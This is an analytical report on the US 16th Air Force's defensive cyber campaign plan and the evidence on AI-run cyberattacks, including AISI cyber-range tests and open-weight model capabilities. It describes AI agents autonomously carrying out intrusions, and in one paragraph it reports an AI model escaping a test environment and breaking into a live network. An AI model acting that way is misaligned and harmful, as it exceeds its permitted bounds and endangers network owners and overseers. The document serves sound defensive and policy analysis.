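# The Air Forces Cyber plan against faster, AI-enabled cyberattacks

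## The speech, the command and the plan in outline

Air Forces Cyber, also called the 16th Air Force, is the part of the US Air Force that runs and defends the service's computer networks. In August 2026 its commander, Lt. Gen. Thomas Hensley, described a plan for protecting those networks from attackers who use artificial intelligence (AI). The plan, which the command calls a defensive cyber operations campaign plan, has four "lines of effort". Hensley said it was urgent because AI has made attacks much faster and allowed people who used to lack the skill to do advanced hacking.

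### The speech

Hensley spoke in Montgomery, Alabama, on 26 August 2026, at the Department of the Air Force's annual conference on information technology and cyber operations. The organizers expected more than 4,000 attendees, speakers and exhibitors, according to Maxwell Air Force Base's *DAFITC 2026 to advance digital edge from enterprise to orbit*. The event was not open to the public, so the public record of the speech consists mainly of a few short written accounts. Breaking Defense published the fullest, *With AI hackers in mind, Air Forces Cyber develops defensive ‘campaign plan’*, the same week. The command's public affairs office followed with a summary by Guzman, *16th Air Force Advances Cyber Defenses as Frontier AI Reshapes the Joint Kill Chain*. Air Combat Command, the 16th's parent organization, dates that release 3 September. A day later, Bennet (2026) turned the release into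 a one-minute report for the trade site ExecutiveGov, *Air Force Cyber Reveals Plan to Fight Hastening Cyberattacks*.

Hensley said that reconnaissance and the writing of exploits once took "months or years" of specialist work, and that AI agents now "compress those actions into minutes and seconds". An exploit is code or a technique that uses a software flaw to gain access to a computer or control over it. An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps, using software tools and reacting to the results. A model acts as an agent when it scans a network, picks a weak machine, tries an exploit and switches to another if the first fails, but not when it only answers a single question about a software flaw, as a chatbot might.

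Hensley also said that "frontier AI" can carry out all of F2T2EA against a network without human direction. F2T2EA (Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess) is the US military's sequence for attacking a target, which it also calls the kill chain. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

Guzman gives only a paraphrase of Hensley's claim to the audience that frontier models can build exploit chains on their own, making sophisticated hacking highly accessible to non-state actors such as criminals and activists. An exploit chain is a series of exploits in which each one makes the next possible. The first might give an attacker an ordinary user's rights on a web server, and the second an administrator's rights on the same machine. The attacker can then begin lateral movement, which means spreading from that machine to others on the network. Most intruders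 need this step because the machine that is easiest to break into seldom holds what they want.

Reports tend to combine two separate claims, that AI speeds up attacks and that it lets more people carry them out. Bennet reports Hensley as saying that frontier AI uses the F2T2EA sequence to give non-state actors advanced capabilities, whereas in the official release the sequence is part of the argument about speed. Either claim could be true without the other. AI might make an expert team ten times faster but still leave amateurs unable to succeed, or it might help amateurs succeed but work no faster than experts did in 2020. Faster attacks call for faster detection and response, while more attackers call for fewer openings and enough staff or automation to handle many intrusions at once.

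Gen. Adrian Spain, Hensley's superior as head of Air Combat Command, touched on both themes in a keynote at the same conference. He spoke of "reduced barriers to entry" and the speed of technological change, and said that cyberspace would almost certainly be the first contested domain in any conflict, and in many ways already was. The remarks Guzman quotes are about digital innovation in general, not AI specifically, so they show that the two commanders share an outlook but add no evidence for it. In the published accounts, neither general cites a case or a measurement.

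### The command and its networks

The Air Force created the present command, the 16th Air Force, in October 2019 by merging the 24th and 25th Air Forces. The merger put cyber operations, intelligence, electronic warfare and weather forecasting under one commander, as Defense News (2020) reported, and made the 16th the service's first organization for "information warfare". Its headquarters are at Joint Base San Antonio-Lackland in Texas. Hensley, an intelligence officer by background, was deputy commander before Air Combat Command gave him the top post in August 2024.

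About 45,000 people work for the command at 123 locations. The 16th Air Force's official fact sheet gives that figure for the whole organization, which defends Air Force networks but also collects signals intelligence, runs surveillance and forecasts the weather for the joint force. The fact sheet has no separate count of network defenders.

Hensley's chain of command is complicated and limits what he can decide alone. AFCEA's *Air Force Looks To Better Synchronize Defensive Cyber Operations* lists his three titles. As commander of the 16th Air Force, he reports to Air Combat Command and organizes, trains and equips forces for it. As commander of Air Forces Cyber, he leads the Air Force's contribution to US Cyber Command, the joint headquarters for military operations in cyberspace. As commander of Joint Force Headquarters-Cyber (Air Force), he is responsible for planning and carrying out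 offensive and defensive cyber operations in support of four of the military's top-level commands: Cyber, European, Space and Strategic. According to 16th Air Force's *About Sixteenth Air Force (Air Forces Cyber)*, he also answers to the National Security Agency (NSA) for code-breaking and related work, and to the Pentagon's under secretary for intelligence.

For network defense, the most important chain of command runs through Cyber Command. Its head, Rudd (2026), in *Posture Statement of General Joshua M. Rudd*, told the Senate in April 2026 that another of its subordinate commands, the Department of War Cyber Defense Command, operates and defends the military's networks as a whole. (The Department of War is a secondary title that the Department of Defense has used since September 2025.) Cyber Command also works with the regional commands to identify key "terrain" in cyberspace, which guides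 where the services' own defenders concentrate. So a plan for Air Force networks has to fit priorities that others help to set. The same is true of a plan to strike back at an attacker, because Cyber Command assigns the forces that carry out offensive operations under Hensley.

Hensley is in charge of the Department of the Air Force Information Network, which serves both the Air Force and the Space Force. Hensley described its extent in September 2025 on a panel hosted by the Air & Space Forces Association (AFA), and the transcript appears in AFA's *The Expanding Cyber Threat* (2025). The network includes the office computers that airmen use every day, on separate unclassified, secret and top-secret networks, as well as more tightly restricted networks for special programs. It also includes the systems that carry data for weapons and for command and control. Hensley named the logistics network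 of the F-35 fighter, the systems for finding and striking distant targets, global logistics, and the communications through which the president and commanders control nuclear weapons.

He also distinguished information technology (IT) from operational technology (OT), a distinction that matters throughout the plan. IT systems move data, while OT systems move physical things, such as by opening valves, switching electrical substations and pumping fuel. His example of an attack on IT was the 2007 Russian attack on Estonia, which hit banks, news outlets and government agencies. His examples of attacks on OT were Stuxnet, the malicious software that wrecked uranium centrifuges in Iran, and the Russian attacks on Ukraine's electricity grid.

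An air base depends on both kinds, and some of the OT it needs belongs to civilian utilities outside the base. *16th Air Force Accelerates OT Cyber Defense to Secure Warfighting Systems* (Guzman, 2026), a second release from the Montgomery conference, reports that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency observed malicious activity against more than 100 internet-exposed systems in the water and wastewater sector in July 2026.

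### Four lines of effort

The release and the account in Breaking Defense agree on the four lines of effort and mostly on their content:

- Harden: units monitor networks around the clock, respond to signs of a break-in and hunt for intruders who have escaped notice.
- Deliberate Defense: the command decides which networks matter most, nuclear communications and global logistics among them, and concentrates on those.
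- Proactive Cost Imposition: the command tries to make attacks costly for the attacker, which in the official wording means detecting and disrupting them quickly, and in Hensley's spoken version also means deceiving attackers and hitting back.
- Defensive Architecture Design: the Air Force rebuilds its networks around stricter identity checks and internal barriers, so that an intruder who gets in cannot get far.

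The last of these goes by several technical names. Zero trust is a design that checks every user, device and request instead of trusting whatever is already inside the network. Microsegmentation divides a network into small zones and controls the traffic between them, which makes lateral movement harder. Hensley described this work as an Air Force-wide effort led by the service's chief information officer. The command can encourage the work and use the results, but it does not control the schedule.

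The Air Force has not released the plan's full text, or a budget, deadlines or measures of success for it. Hensley said that the Air Force "must field defenses that move just as fast" as attacks lasting minutes or seconds, but there is no public figure for how quickly his units now detect an intruder, and no public target with a date. Without these, outsiders can judge whether a step in the plan is sensible in principle, and sometimes whether work on it has begun, but not whether the command is meeting its own goal.

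Hensley told the Montgomery audience that the command had developed a campaign plan for offensive cyber operations in 2025, before the defensive one, but he did not describe it. Such secrecy is normal for offensive operations, but it leaves unclear how the two plans relate in the third line of effort, where defense overlaps with attack.

### From coordination to AI

Hensley first spoke publicly about the defensive plan on 22 September 2025, at the AFA panel near Washington. The reason he gave was organizational, not AI. The cybersecurity service providers, who watch networks continuously, and the cyber protection teams, who go in after particular intruders, were in different wings of the command, which had treated their work as separate missions. The new plan would bring them together. "They're really doing the same thing in a different way," he said, in Breaking Defense's *To ‘harmonize’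 better* (2025). A spokesperson told the outlet that the idea had grown out of earlier work on "mission thread defense", which means tracing everything a mission depends on, from hardware to data, and protecting the whole sequence.

Hensley had China in mind as the enemy. He spent much of his time on Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group with a long-standing foothold in American water, energy and transport systems, and on Salt Typhoon, which had got into telephone networks. He said destructive attacks of that kind during a war over Taiwan would amount to "total war" by his own definition, and DefenseScoop put the phrase in its headline. He spoke of triage and a data strategy for handling the large volume of data that new network sensors would produce, again without mentioning AI.

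Eleven months later AI had become the stated reason for the plan, but from what officials have published, its contents had not changed very much. Monitoring and hunting, which Hensley had described on the panel as two jobs in need of coordination, now make up the first line of effort. The second includes the systems he had named as most in need of protection. The fourth includes zero trust, which was already on his list of projects under way across the service. Only Proactive Cost Imposition has no clear counterpart in what he said in 2025. None of the published descriptions of the four lines includes a measure that exists only because of AI, although Air Combat Command (2026) refers in an official photo caption to a strategy to "outpace autonomous AI threats at machine speed".

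The plan began as a way of getting two groups of human defenders to work together, but its measures can also help against AI-enabled attacks. An unpatched server is a weakness whether a person or an AI agent finds it, and barriers inside a network slow down both. However, a plan with that origin is not obviously suited to attacks that unfold in seconds. The command bears the burden of showing that it is, and has yet to explain publicly what it altered when the threat changed.

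Hensley's explanation is that the threat arrived suddenly. "Was anybody talking about frontier AI models six months ago? No," he said in Montgomery, after giving the same answer about the previous year. Taken literally, this is wrong. On 14 July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The office called them "Frontier AI Companies" in the headline of its announcement (CDAO, 2025) and explained the term in the text.

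The moderator of the panel where Hensley announced his plan asked Charleen Laughlin, the Space Force's deputy chief for cyber and data, which technology was most likely to disrupt American use of cyberspace. Laughlin named AI in the hands of adversaries, who could use it to automate misinformation and "to automate exploits" faster than a more cautious United States could keep up with. In the transcript AFA published, Hensley speaks next, answering a question about money. He said he would spend it on replacing outdated equipment or, failing that, on the units that monitor the networks.

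A documented case followed within two months. On 13 November 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported that a group it judged to be Chinese and state-sponsored had used its coding tool, Claude Code, against roughly thirty organizations, including some government agencies, and had broken into a few. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) estimates that AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work, with human operators stepping in at perhaps four to six decision points in each intrusion campaign. The company wrote that cybersecurity had reached an "inflection point", the phrase Hensley used in Montgomery nine months later. It also warned that less experienced groups could now attempt attacks on this scale, which is almost the same as Hensley's claim about access.

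In February 2026, about six months before the speech, Google reported that attackers were using its Gemini models at every stage of their operations. The Pentagon's head of cyber policy relayed this to a House committee in April and urged the department to adopt frontier AI "at speed" (Sutton, 2026, *Statement by Honorable Katherine Sutton*). A week later, Rudd told senators that Cyber Command already had an AI task force in one of its units, a general in charge of applying AI to cyber operations, and a five-year AI roadmap drawn up with the department. The 16th Air Force had a longer history with the technology. In September 2024, *Air Force's information warfare hub seeks high-tech sensors, AI tools* (Albon, 2024) described its year-long push to build up its AI capabilities.

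Hensley asked whether anyone had been talking about "this kind of capability" and called it "a rather recent development". Read more generously, he may have meant models able to run an attack from start to finish, rather than AI in general. If so, he has a point about how quickly the capability developed, even if his dates are wrong. Anthropic wrote that the features its attackers relied on had been absent or far less mature only a year before. Hensley's own attitude had also changed. At the end of the 2025 panel, he told the audience that he had once tried to learn hacking from a book, reached page 20 and picked up a different book, and that nobody becomes a hacker that way. By August 2026 he was warning that AI had made sophisticated hacking available to almost anyone who wanted it.

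It was possible to plan for this. The warnings were public while the defensive plan was still taking shape, and one came from a colleague on the same stage.

Hensley went on to discuss who gains from the new models, and his view differs from Sutton's. Sutton told Congress that "first movers" who adopt AI rapidly will gain an advantage over "fast followers". Hensley worried about the followers, who he said have the "second mover advantage" because they can learn from what the first movers have done and build more powerful tools from it. If he is right, early adoption protects the Air Force less than Sutton's argument implies, because followers can copy each advance.

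## How AI shortens an attack, and what the measurements show

Hensley claims that frontier AI can run the whole F2T2EA sequence by itself, and tests support this. Breaking Defense quoted him as saying such attacks "are possible today". By Guzman's account, he also claims that AI cuts the time from months or years to minutes and seconds, but the evidence for this is much weaker. Some single steps do go that fast, but the AI-run attacks with published times mostly took hours or days.

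### The six steps on a network

F2T2EA suits physical targets most obviously. Against a mobile missile launcher, it means noticing that there is a launcher in the area, pinning down its position, following it as it moves, choosing a weapon, firing, and checking the result. Hensley did not explain in his published remarks how each step applies to a network, but the terms carry over fairly easily:

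- Find: the attacker looks for the target's computers and accounts that outsiders can reach. Scanning programs have done the searching for decades. A model takes over the reading, which means going through a mass of results and deciding which deserve a closer look.
- Fix: the attacker works out what a promising machine is, what software it runs and what it connects to. A model does the work of an analyst who checks the scan results against technical documentation.
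- Track: the attacker keeps this picture up to date, because administrators install patches, change passwords and replace machines. People do this tedious job now and then, while a model can do it all the time.
- Target: the attacker chooses a weakness and a route, and prepares an exploit. Here a model stands in for the scarcest specialist, someone who can turn a software flaw into working code.
- Engage: the attacker uses the exploit, gets in and heads for the goal. A model replaces the operator at the keyboard, who types a command, reads the error message and tries something else.
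- Assess: the attacker checks what the last action achieved and decides what to do next. This is the operator's judgment, and an AI agent has to supply it after every action if no person is watching.

An attacker usually has to go through the sequence several times, because most stages of an intrusion require finding and engaging something new. Booz Allen Hamilton's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), a consultancy's study of AI in cyberattacks, divides an intrusion into seven stages: reconnaissance, first access, a lasting foothold, theft of passwords or other credentials, higher privileges, lateral movement, and the final objective, which is typically control of the whole network. Ordinary software made the individual actions fast long before AI. The slow part was the time between actions, when a person had to read, think, look things up and sleep, and an agent saves most of the time there.

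Attackers still use AI more for some steps of an attack than for others. Defense One's *AI can now power every stage of a cyberattack* reports that the security company Check Point found attackers using AI in some form at every stage, sometimes for thousands of commands in one intrusion. One of the company's executives said this did not amount to fully autonomous hacking. In June 2026 Anthropic published a study of 832 accounts that had misused its models. HODL FM reported that 560 of them (67.3 percent) had used AI to help write malicious software, and only 54 (6.5 percent) for lateral movement. In Hensley's terms, most of these users wanted help with Target and few with the later part of Engage. The study covers only people Anthropic caught on its own service, so it may not represent more careful attackers.

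### Three meanings of speed

People who say that AI speeds up attacks may be referring to any of three periods. Preparation time runs from the choice of a victim until the attacker is ready to strike. Breakout time runs from an intruder's first access to the first lateral movement. Disclosure-to-exploit time runs from the public announcement of a software flaw to the first attack that uses it.

Defenders face different problems when preparation, breakout time or disclosure-to-exploit time gets shorter. Attackers prepare mostly outside the defender's network, so faster preparation means more attacks and less warning, but a monitoring team still has as long as before to deal with each one. Breakout time is how long that team has to confine an intruder to a single machine, and disclosure-to-exploit time is how long administrators have to install a patch.

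Hensley conflated two of these. His "months or years" referred to preparation, but his conclusion that defenses must move just as fast is about responding to an intruder. Faster preparation alone would not require a faster response. The need for one depends on what happens after a break-in, and the data on that come from different sources and cover mostly human attackers.

### Preparing an attack

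The clearest example of shorter preparation is VoidLink, a toolkit for remotely controlling infected computers. Check Point's researchers first thought a team had spent several months building it, but later found that a single developer had produced its roughly 88,000 lines of code in under a week with a commercial AI coding tool, Defense One reported. The "several months" is only an estimate of how long the work would have taken without AI, but the researchers made it before they knew how long it had actually taken. Check Point also described a ransomware group, the Gentlemen, that used AI to help build internal tools, including a management platform that took three days.

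Other cases include both preparation and the attack itself. Morris reports in *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow* that in the second quarter of 2026, Google's threat researchers saw a criminal break into a cloud system, then use an AI chatbot to build and run a mass theft of login credentials in less than six hours. The security firm Sygnia found that a lone hacker using AI spent 72 hours on a cloud attack that would normally have taken weeks, according to Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026).

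Those time savings are large, but much smaller than the one Hensley described. Cutting a month's work to ten minutes would make it more than 4,000 times faster, while cutting three weeks to 72 hours makes it seven times faster. Security firms report nearly all such cases and choose which ones to publicize. None of the cases compares the attacker with a similar one doing the same job without AI.

Hensley's claim depends most on AI's ability to write exploits, and in 2026 experts disagreed about how far that ability had advanced. On 7 April, Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered so dangerous that it launched a program worth more than $100 million to let selected organizations use the model to secure their software. Skeptics thought the company was exaggerating, pointing out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos on a range of tests and had been released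 without causing a catastrophe.

In June, the research group Epoch AI collected the public evidence on Mythos's cyber capabilities. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) treats finding a flaw and exploiting it as separate skills. For exploitation, Epoch AI combined about 15 sets of test problems into one index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that trend (90 percent confidence interval of three to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (interval of one to five months). Skeptics had some reason to doubt Mythos's lead, because some of their comparisons used an early version that was close to GPT-5.5, and several of the tests had become too easy to separate the two models.

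Epoch AI was less sure how much Mythos improved on earlier models at finding flaws. Recorded serious flaws at 21 notable organizations rose to 142 percent above the 2025 baseline in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Anthropic was offering up to $100 million in free use of its models at the time, and more searching finds more flaws even if the model is no better. When the maintainers of curl, which is widely used and heavily audited software, tried Mythos after other AI scanners, it found one minor flaw. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that the main improvements were probably fewer false alarms and better judgment of which flaws were serious.

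The abilities behind Hensley's warning were therefore more than marketing. However, the seven-month lead over the trend shows which problems a model can solve, not how quickly it solves them. The closest the review comes to a measure of speed is a claim by Palo Alto Networks, a security vendor, that frontier models did a year's worth of penetration testing (authorized attempts to break in) in under three weeks, which would be at least 17 times faster.

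Models have improved since that review. The testing firm Irregular gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra real software to examine. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes how the model found a previously unknown flaw in a widely used open-source database system and wrote a working exploit for it. Epoch AI had found the evidence for Mythos unclear on one of these two tasks.

### How much a model can do alone

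The best public evidence on autonomy comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. One of its measures is the length of task a model can finish by itself. AISI gives a model many self-contained hacking problems and assigns each one the time a human expert would need. It timed experts on more than a third of the problems and estimated the rest. It then calculates the task length at which the model succeeds 80 percent of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, that length was 16 minutes, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*.

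Those 16 minutes are the time a human would need, and they indicate how hard a problem the model can handle. The model itself might take one minute or an hour, so a trend in this measure does not necessarily mean that the speed of attacks is changing.

In November 2025 AISI estimated that the task length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised this to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024. Over a year, the task length would grow by a factor of 2.8 at the slower rate and 5.9 at the faster one, so 16 minutes would become about 45 or 94 minutes. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 later exceeded both trends, and AISI said it could not tell whether they were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

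The estimate of 4.7 months holds up reasonably well. Leaving out any single model gives an estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The research organization METR's data on general software tasks imply 4.2 months, and a separate analysis of hacking tasks, *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity*, found about five. But the method no longer works at the top end, because AISI had only six problems that would take an expert eight hours or more, the longest of them 12 hours, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. It did so with a limit of 2.5 million tokens (the small units of text that a model reads and writes) per problem, which AISI says understates what models can do.

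AISI also tests models on simulated networks called cyber ranges, because short problems do not show whether a model can keep an attack going across a network. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company network with about 20 machines in four subnetworks. The model has to steal data from a protected internal database, which takes 32 steps in nine groups, according to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026). AISI estimates that an expert would need about 20 hours.

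AI models progressed quickly on the range. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports that, with a budget of 10 million tokens, the average number of steps completed rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o, released in August 2024, to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Raising the budget to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59 percent and required no extra skill from the person running the test. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range, in three of its ten attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. A newer version of the same model finished it in six of ten. AISI noted that abilities can jump like this without a new model being released.

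The steps are not equally hard, however. In the earlier study, the best run covered 22 of the 32 steps (69 percent), but those steps accounted for only about six of the 14 hours (43 percent) that the researchers then estimated an expert would need. That estimate has since risen from 14 hours to 20, so "20 expert hours" is a rough estimate.

AISI's other early range, Cooling Tower, simulates a seven-step attack on industrial controls, so it is closer to an attack on the pumps and substations that an air base depends on. The best models in the earlier study completed an average of 1.2 to 1.4 steps. The first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested also failed to finish, but it got stuck in the office systems that come before the industrial ones, so the result showed little about its ability to attack industrial controls. The newer version finished Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts,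 which no model had done before.

Both ranges were easier than a real attack on the Air Force would be. The model began with access to the network, faced no human defenders or security tools, and incurred no penalty for setting off an alarm. This affects speed as well as difficulty, because human intruders often work slowly to avoid notice, and the model had no reason to. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) tested models in June 2026 on networks with some defenses. The models got past some of these but left warning signs, and their results varied a good deal between runs, so the paper rates them as far from reliable at carrying out an attack from start to finish.

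AISI's published results for The Last Ones and Cooling Tower give steps and tokens but no elapsed times. In December 2026, AISI published times for Zero Energy, a harder and better protected range, again with no human defenders watching. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the median run took 15.4 hours for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took five hours and 18 minutes, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

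These results are much better evidence that AI-enabled attacks can be "autonomous" than that they take "minutes and seconds". The International AI Safety Report 2026 concluded that AI systems "cannot reliably execute long, multi-stage attack sequences" without people, as quoted in TechInformed's *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans*. That conclusion is out of date for networks that nobody is watching, since GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. OpenAI now places both Astra models at the "Critical" level of its own risk scale. It defines a Critical model as one that can write working exploits for unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. This definition is close to what Hensley said in August.

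### Breakout time

The security company CrowdStrike (2026) reported that criminal intruders had an average breakout time of 29 minutes in 2025, and that the fastest took 27 seconds. In one intrusion, the thieves began copying data out within four minutes of getting in.

CrowdStrike described the new average breakout time of 29 minutes as "a 65% increase in speed from 2024". At that speed, intruders take 1/1.65 as long as before, so the 2024 average must have been about 48 minutes (29 × 1.65). Breakout time therefore fell by about 19 minutes, or 40 percent, rather than 65 percent.

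CrowdStrike attributes the change to AI, but its figures do not isolate AI's effect. The average breakout time covers all the criminal intrusions in its data, whether or not the intruders used AI. The company says attackers who use AI increased their operations by 89 percent, but its announcement gives no separate breakout time for them, so readers cannot test the claim by comparing them with other attackers. CrowdStrike also has a commercial interest, since it sells software that detects intruders and advertises it at the end of the announcement.

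Other changes in crime could explain much of the fall. CrowdStrike itself says that intruders increasingly use trusted accounts and cloud services, and someone with a valid login can often move to the next machine without an exploit. Criminal groups have also divided up the work. Some break in and then pass the access to others, who steal data or demand a ransom. The median time before this hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, according to Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026). It fell because the first group increasingly installs the second group's tools during the initial break-in. Hand-off and breakout are different events, but the example shows that better organization can greatly speed up an intrusion without AI.

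The breakout figures also leave out the opponents that worry Hensley most, because CrowdStrike's average covers only crime. State-sponsored spies often have reasons to be patient, and a group like Volt Typhoon gains little from breaking out in half a minute. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, found that the median time intruders spent in a network before anyone noticed them rose from 11 days to 14 in its latest reporting period. It attributed the rise largely to long-running espionage and to North Koreans who had obtained remote IT jobs under false pretenses.

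The fastest cases still matter for planning. No human team can read an alert, decide what it means and cut off a machine in 27 seconds, so only an automatic response or a barrier already in place could stop an intruder that fast, whether the attacker used AI or an ordinary script.

### From disclosure to exploitation

When a software company announces a flaw, it usually also releases a patch, and attackers can study both to find the weakness. Administrators then have to install the patch before someone writes an exploit. Models help attackers here because only the exploit is missing, and exploit writing is the skill in which Epoch AI found the clearest gain. According to Defense One, Check Point said that a newly disclosed flaw now becomes a working exploit "within hours".

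In 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency revised its guidance to give organizations three days to fix the most dangerous flaws and up to 60 days for the least urgent. It cited attackers' use of AI as a reason. Sergey Shykevich, who leads threat intelligence at Check Point, said organizations should ideally patch a flaw within several hours of its discovery, but admitted that this was nearly impossible.

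Faster patching cannot help when attackers know of a flaw before the vendor announces it. CrowdStrike says that 42 percent of vulnerabilities "were exploited before public disclosure", presumably meaning 42 percent of those that were exploited at all. The National CIO Review's *Speed Access Reuse and Limited Visibility Define Recent Cyberattacks* reports that Mandiant put the time from patch to exploitation at minus seven days, which means that exploitation came a week before the patch. The same article adds that most breaches still begin with common security gaps.

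It is unclear how much AI contributed to the figure of minus seven days. Spies and well-funded criminals were using secret flaws before any model could find one. AI could lower the figure by finding flaws for attackers, but it could also raise it if defenders find and fix them first, as Anthropic's program for Mythos Preview was meant to help them do. Meanwhile, network owners need ways to detect and contain intruders who enter through unannounced flaws.

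### Attacks on real organizations

The espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 remains the best-documented attack that AI largely ran. The company estimated that AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work, which allows a rough check on how much time it could have saved. If those percentages represent hours that people would otherwise have spent, and the AI did its share instantly, the remaining 10 to 20 percent would still take people as long as before. The campaign could then go at most five to ten times faster, and three months of work would shrink to between nine and 18 days. Anthropic was estimating work, not hours, so the true figures could be quite different. But the time people spend would still limit the attack's speed, so an attack lasting minutes would need almost no human work.

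In July 2026 an AI model escaped from a test environment and broke into the live network of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Booz Allen Hamilton counts this as a complete autonomous attack in the real world, although it began in a test rather than with a hostile group.

By mid-August, according to the same report, suspected Chinese operators had "reportedly deployed autonomous capabilities" against several government organizations in an Asian country. This would be the closest match to Hensley's warning, since a state would have used AI against governments less than two weeks before he spoke. But the report does not name the country or specify how much of the work people did, how long the attacks took or what they achieved. The consultancy also uses the case to argue that the United States should speed up its own AI-based offense and defense.

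Criminals also use AI to carry out attacks. Axios, citing research by the security firm Sysdig, reported that a single hacker used AI agents for most of a ransomware operation known as JadePuffer, including writing the exploit code, stealing the data and negotiating with the victim. Check Point said it had seen criminal groups break into government agencies "at scale" with AI as the main operator.

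There are probably more such attacks than anyone has counted. In most of Check Point's cases, AI's role was discovered because the attacker made a mistake or the model's provider noticed, not because the victim's security tools detected it. An attacker who makes no mistakes and runs a downloaded model on private machines would avoid both kinds of discovery. If victims cannot tell an AI intruder from a human one, nobody can calculate a separate breakout time for AI, and the Air Force would have the same difficulty with its own networks.

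## Who can now use AI to hack: price, downloadable models and safeguards

Hensley's second claim, as Guzman paraphrases it, is that frontier AI makes sophisticated hacking "highly accessible" to non-state actors. Much of the best evidence came after he spoke. In July 2026 a Chinese engineer released a free AI hacking tool called ARTEX, and criminals were using it by August. According to the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), the tool lets people with "minimal technical expertise" run complex attacks on several targets at once. Hensley was largely right about access. The word "sophisticated" is harder to defend, because ARTEX exploits familiar kinds of flaws and the least skilled attackers still make beginners' mistakes.

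### What an attacker used to need

Stealing a company's data used to take skill, time, money and usually a team. Skill took the longest to acquire. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* grades hacking problems by how much cybersecurity experience a person would need to solve them. An "apprentice" problem takes about one to three years of experience, a "practitioner" problem three to ten, and an "expert" problem ten or more. Attackers also spent time reading scan results, trying exploits and starting again after failures. They paid for servers, tools and sometimes a way in that another criminal had already found. They usually needed a team because few people can do all the work of finding flaws, writing malicious software, running an intrusion and extorting the victim, and nobody can do it all on dozens of networks at once.

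AI models now supply much of the technical knowledge needed for hacking and do nearly all of the tedious work. One person can direct many agents, which reduces the need for a team. Someone still has to choose victims worth attacking, turn stolen records into money and avoid arrest. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike left out these tasks when he said in ABC News' *What is ARTEX* (2026) that attackers have outsourced the capability and "now you only need the intent to be successful".

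### Models that anyone can download

The strongest models are closed, meaning that their developers keep them on their own servers and let customers use them only through a website or a programming interface. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, the numbers a model learned in training, so anyone can download, run and alter the model. The time open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones is therefore a rough guide to how long a new hacking ability stays under its developer's control.

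In July 2026 AISI published its first public estimate of that gap. It used 70 short problems: 18 for people with a technical background but little knowledge of security, 25 for apprentices, 19 for practitioners and eight for experts. Each model had five attempts at each problem. GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released in June, did about as well at all four skill levels as the best closed models of four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro, also Chinese and open-weight, matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

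The open-weight models did less well on simulated networks. On The Last Ones, the 32-step range, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not among the best at hacking even when new. AISI put the overall gap at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. It considers the range results weaker evidence because it has few ranges, and it thinks its setup slightly understated the open-weight models' abilities.

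AISI estimates that the length of the tasks models can handle doubles every 4.7 months. If open-weight models follow the same trend as closed ones, a model four to seven months behind can handle tasks 36 to 55 percent as long as the leader can. But the closed models in the comparison all came out before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and AISI warned that its result does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the jump those two made. If the gap stayed the same, an open-weight equal of Mythos Preview would have appeared between August and November 2026.

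The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American study, found that the model reached step 17 of the cyber range The Last Ones on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 finished the range in one of ten attempts, about three months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the first model to finish it.

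Kimi K3 was much further behind at writing exploits. The same study tested it on 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs embedded in web pages. The most serious outcome is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any code on the victim's machine. The most capable models achieved this for an average of 20 flaws, while Kimi K3 achieved it for none.

Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found a similar split. Kimi K3 was the first open-weight model to solve any of the firm's multi-stage attack scenarios, which closed models only began to solve in early 2026. But it produced no verified result when asked to find and exploit new flaws in real software. So open-weight models are catching up faster at moving through a weak network than at the specialist work that Hensley said once took months or years.

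The largest downloadable models are also hard to run. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which would take up about 1.4 terabytes even at four bits each. Few people own a machine that can run a model that size, so most would have to rent one or pay a hosting company. Smaller models don't have this problem, and some have become good at hacking too.

### What an attack run costs

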